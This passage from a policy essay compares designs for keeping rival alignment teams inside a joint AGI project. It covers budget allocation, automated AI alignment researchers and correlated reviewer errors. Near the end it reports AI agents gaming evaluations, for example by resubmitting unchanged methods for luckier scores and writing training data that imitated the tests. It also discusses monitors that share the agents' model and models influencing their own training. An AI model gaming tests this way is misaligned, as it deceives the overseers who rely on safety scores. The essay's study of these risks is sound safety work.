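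Bengio doesn't want a single strong authority over all the laboratories because it would be a single point of failure. He worries mostly about political failures, such as a democracy collapsing or a government wanting its laboratory to work on military dominance. But keeping the laboratories independent would also protect unusual methods. If several governments paid for a laboratory, one minister who disliked its approach couldn't end its work.

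Pooled computing power is the weak point. If the umbrella organisation supplied 80% of the computing power a laboratory needed for a large training run, a laboratory that lost this support could keep its method but test it with only a fifth of the computation. Bengio also wants the laboratories to share their defensive methods with each other but keep them secret from the public. The laboratories would therefore be each other's main critics, which makes it more important that they really differ.

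Hausenloy and colleagues would keep tighter control in their fallback version of MAGIC, which would have fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Each laboratory would set its own scientific direction, but the hardware could still be in one place, because researchers can use it remotely. Whoever controlled the hardware would then decide whether a laboratory could try its ideas at full scale. Unlike Bengio's laboratories, MAGIC's couldn't look for computing power elsewhere, because large training runs outside the consortium would be illegal.

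If MAGIC applied its requirement for a proof of safety to every laboratory, a laboratory whose method produced only strong evidence could study its model but not scale it up. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that even this limited independence would make security and control harder.

### Several companies working for one project

Under MacAskill's 2026 draft for Forethought, the project could hire one or more companies. If it hired both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it would keep both their alignment methods, while the member governments limited what values the models could have. This would probably preserve more of today's expertise than MAGIC would.

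The draft treaty also gives the project ownership of the models and other intellectual property. A company that lost its contract would therefore leave its best model with the project and need the project's permission to train another frontier model. Its engineers would still know the method, but the project could use them again only if they hadn't moved on to other work.

Hiring a second company would also reduce the size of the largest training run. If the budget allowed one run ten times larger than usual, two companies could each have one five times larger. Five times is still within the range MacAskill suggests, so his plan could include two contractors if its members accepted a smaller lead over outsiders.

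Tom Davidson has described in more detail the compromise in which a central project trains the only base model and several companies build on it. His "Pre-Training Project" would be the only Western project allowed to increase the computation used in the first stage of training.

The project would do almost nothing else except judge which techniques for further training were safe and turn its base model into agents that do AI research. The companies would choose how to align the assistants they sold, but only the project would align the agents that helped to build the next model. An alignment failure in those agents could be the most dangerous kind, because they could pass it on to their successors.

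Davidson mainly aims to limit the project's power, and he thinks it will take more work to establish whether the limits would hold. The companies would at least have their own customers and revenue, so the project couldn't simply close them. But it could stop supplying them with new models, and their old ones would soon be hard to sell.

### Teams inside one institution

At the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, programme directors would have to earn the freedom to award grants and choose partners. A candidate would first spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. The plan would have to state what resources the programme needed, how to measure its success and when outsiders should review it. Programmes would last five to seven years.

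Long programmes with few reviews protect methods that are slow to produce results. If each review has a 10% chance of closing a programme, one reviewed every year for six years has a 53% chance of surviving. With two reviews, the chance is 81%.

The laboratory would also employ "systems engineers" to connect its programmes. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest these engineers could break a deadlock in which researchers won't develop algorithms for a chip that doesn't exist, and hardware engineers won't build the chip until somebody needs it. An alignment method that requires a different base model could face the same deadlock. But engineers who carry ideas and tools between programmes may also make the programmes more alike.

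Hastings-Woodhouse describes the most closely integrated design, for a project run by the American government. It would have a separate team for each safety research agenda it chose to pursue, because nobody knows which will produce results. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising. An international project could organise its safety research the same way.

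A good time to merge teams can look exactly like a bad one, because in both cases one method has just had a series of good results. Regular meetings could also let one team's unlucky results mislead the others, as happened in Zollman's group of six. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify who would decide on a merger, but the project she proposes would have a board of technical experts with legal power over major decisions such as new training runs. The board could also refuse any merger that would leave all the remaining methods relying on the same assumption.

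Her plan would also let technical staff raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. The process would have to resolve these concerns as well as record them. A team facing closure could use it to argue that the project was about to lose its only protection against a particular kind of failure.

| Design | What the teams decide | What the centre decides | What could end a team's frontier work |
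| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio's network | Methods and staff | Safety standards, perhaps shared computing power | Loss of most of its computing power |
| MAGIC's fallback | Scientific direction | Who may train large models, when to stop | Loss of access to the hardware |
| Several contractors | Methods, staff and tools | Contracts, limits on the models' values | Loss of the contract |
| Davidson's project | Further training for products | The base model and AI research agents | Loss of access to new base models |
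| European laboratory | Grants, partners and research plans | Which programmes start and continue | A bad review or the end of the term |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's teams | Day-to-day research | Research agendas and training runs | A merger or a new agenda |

### Choosing between methods before they are ready

A project with several methods has to decide how long to fund each. Suppose eight methods share a budget B over three equal rounds, and the project drops the half with the worst results after each of the first two rounds. Machine-learning researchers call this successive halving.

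| Round | Methods | Budget for each | Total so far for each survivor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | B/24 | B/24 |
| 2 | 4 | B/12 | B/8 |
| 3 | 2 | B/6 | 7B/24 |

The two finalists receive 58% of the budget between them, and the four methods dropped first receive 17%. Dividing the money evenly would give every method B/8, which is too little for a frontier-scale trial if one costs B/6. The three rounds would pay for two such trials. Dropping methods early is therefore a reasonable way to afford large trials.

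Small trials could eliminate a method that works only at scale. Debate might be such a method, if models have to be very capable before they can expose each other's subtler lies. Suppose a method shows no benefit in any trial smaller than B/8. Its results in the first two rounds then provide no evidence of its value. It has a one in four chance of reaching the final round, the first in which it could work, if its ranking in those earlier rounds is random, and no chance if it ranks last.

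The project could reserve one of the two final places for a method that small trials can't test fairly and let the remaining methods compete for the other. The method with the best small-scale results would still get a large trial, but the runner-up would not. Since every team would like to claim that its method needs a larger trial, the project should make each team predict what a small trial will show if the claim is true. The plans that Petropoulos and colleagues require from programme directors could include these predictions.

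The finalists may also be too similar. If five of the eight methods share an assumption, there is a 36% chance that both finalists will come from those five, even if the results are random. The chance is higher if those five have better tools because more people have worked on them. The project could avoid this by giving the second finalist's place to the best method that doesn't share the winner's main assumption.

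### Thousands of AI researchers

AI systems that do research could make small trials cheap enough for a project to keep testing many more methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, one of two Anthropic studies of such systems, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two people had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap that such training is meant to close. According to Anthropic, the agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

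Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the same study's warning that agents working in parallel can all converge on a few directions. The researchers had the most success when a person gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. Even then, the best method didn't generalise to Claude Sonnet 4.

The second study covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe, the agents worked on each failure in the same way:

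1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked that the code followed the rules, such as a ban on using test questions for training.
4. Each agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on several safety tests and checked that it hadn't become less capable.
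6. The agents saw all the results on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved results on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

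The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. In a more practical test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That score covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the model was almost as well aligned overall.

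The agents produced 1,601 methods in the main experiments, but many of them were alike. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity mainly to the published research, which the agents followed closely.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy,

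H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods in family i. H is 0 if every method belongs to one family and 3 if all eight are equally common. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Later, both kinds of team were near 0.4, which is about as varied as using 1.3 families equally.

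This convergence did no visible harm in the study, as teams with more varied starting ideas did no better. Sharing may have helped, because the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the researchers stopped agents from seeing each other's results, though they ran each version only once. But public tests could show these agents whether a method worked. Without such tests, a thousand agents could agree on the wrong method and be unable to tell.

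The AI Security Institute, a British government body, examined that harder case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI researchers with the same weights and training may make more closely related mistakes than people do. If ten studies conclude that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be overconfident. If the new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at once.

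The effect on reviewing can be large. Suppose n AI reviewers each estimate how safe a model is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand AI reviewers are worth about five independent ones, and adding more would barely help. The true correlation is unknown and probably differs from task to task.

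Thousands of AI researchers built on one model can try many methods, but their judgement of those methods should count for little more than one opinion. In Anthropic's main experiments, even the monitor that checked the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents. Today a developer can use another company's model as a second check. An exclusive project might eventually have only one family of models to use, unless it deliberately kept another.

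Automation would help most in the early rounds of the allocation example. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150, so a project could keep all eight methods going in small trials for much longer. Automation would save much less in the last round, where most of the cost is computing power. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and 30-minute training runs followed by standard tests could miss them.

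Their results also suggest that small trials are better for identifying bad methods than for choosing between good ones. For deception, they tested four methods in longer simulated conversations, where lower scores are safer. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. They repeated this check for only one other failure, with a similar result. If this pattern holds generally, a project could drop the worst methods fairly safely but should be reluctant to choose a single winner by score.

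### Rules that a later director can change

In Forethought's 2024 analysis, Hadshar and Davidson object that any checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. They were discussing limits on the project's power, but the point also applies to rival alignment teams. A director may only have to change a budget to end an internal team's method, whereas ending a competitor's method against its will requires buying the company, banning its work or driving it out of business.

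When separate companies work on alignment, the managers of any one company can abandon its method whenever they like, but their decision can't end the work at the other companies.

The best safeguard for rival teams inside the project is to make them hard to close. A treaty could fund each team several years in advance, guarantee it a share of the computing power and require a two-thirds vote to end its work. MacAskill's draft already requires that majority to choose a contractor or amend the treaty. But he also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and his treaty is only an interim arrangement. Its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Any guarantee for rival teams would then be open to renegotiation.

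No treaty clause could guarantee that a very powerful project would obey its own checks, but protecting alignment teams may be easier than preventing a seizure of power. People who want to close a team will usually be trying to save money or back a more promising method, and people with such ordinary motives generally obey voting rules.

A right to leave would protect teams better. If the project closed a team, its members could take a copy of their model to a university or company and continue their work there under inspection. An exclusive project would have to write this exception into its ban on outside work from the start, because leaders who had just rejected a team's method would have little reason to grant an exception later. The laboratories in Bengio's network wouldn't need this right, since they would already be separate organisations.

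### Rivalry without a race

Successive halving could encourage teams inside a joint project to race each other, because a team that lost a round would lose its computing power. Bengio wants some competition between laboratories, but with only slight pressure, and he would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

A joint project can choose what its teams compete for, which is much harder to do in a market. It could give every team in the final round the same computing power and the same limit on capability, and make all decisions about release itself. It could also reward teams for finding flaws in each other's models. Under these rules, a team would gain little by making its own model more capable.

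The teams would still compete for good test results, and some might cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated the tests. People who could lose their jobs after a bad result might be tempted to cheat in similar ways.

Even honest teams can produce methods that only improve scores on the test used to judge them. Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions. The best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. A project should therefore use several tests and keep at least one secret from all the teams. This would make cheating harder, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that no one had thought to test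 for.

### More models to protect

Separate teams give thieves more models to steal and more security systems to attack. Rival teams inside one project could share a data centre and its guards, but each would still have its own model and staff.

Separating the teams can also limit the damage from a single spy. If members of each team can reach only their own model, a spy can steal only one. The teams would have to give up some of this protection to check each other's work. They could do much of the checking by questioning a rival's model without copying its weights, and use a supervised room for work that requires the weights.

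The allocation example also limits the number of dangerous models. Eight teams would work on models in the first round, but only the last two remaining would train frontier models. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly would divide their laboratory into security tiers and mostly restrict outside partners to the less sensitive work. Two frontier models are still harder to protect than one, so a project that expected a serious attempt at theft might reasonably accept fewer rival approaches near the end.

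### One base model for every team

A base model shared by every team is the clearest source of common-cause failure in a joint project. Davidson's project would have a shared model by design, and the teams Hastings-Woodhouse describes might share one to save money.

Teams have good reason to share a base model in early trials. If two teams start with the same model and their results differ, the difference probably comes from their methods. A team that finds a fault in the shared model can also warn all the others. But in the final round, when the project is deciding what to rely on, at least one team should use a base model that a different group has trained on different data. This would be expensive, and it would be most useful for methods that require building the model differently from the start.

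Two base models would give less protection if the same AI system wrote the training code and reviewed the results for both. The project would need a second AI system for at least some of the reviewing. A project formed by merging several companies would start with several base models and AI research systems, and keeping two of each up to date would probably cost much less than rebuilding one later.
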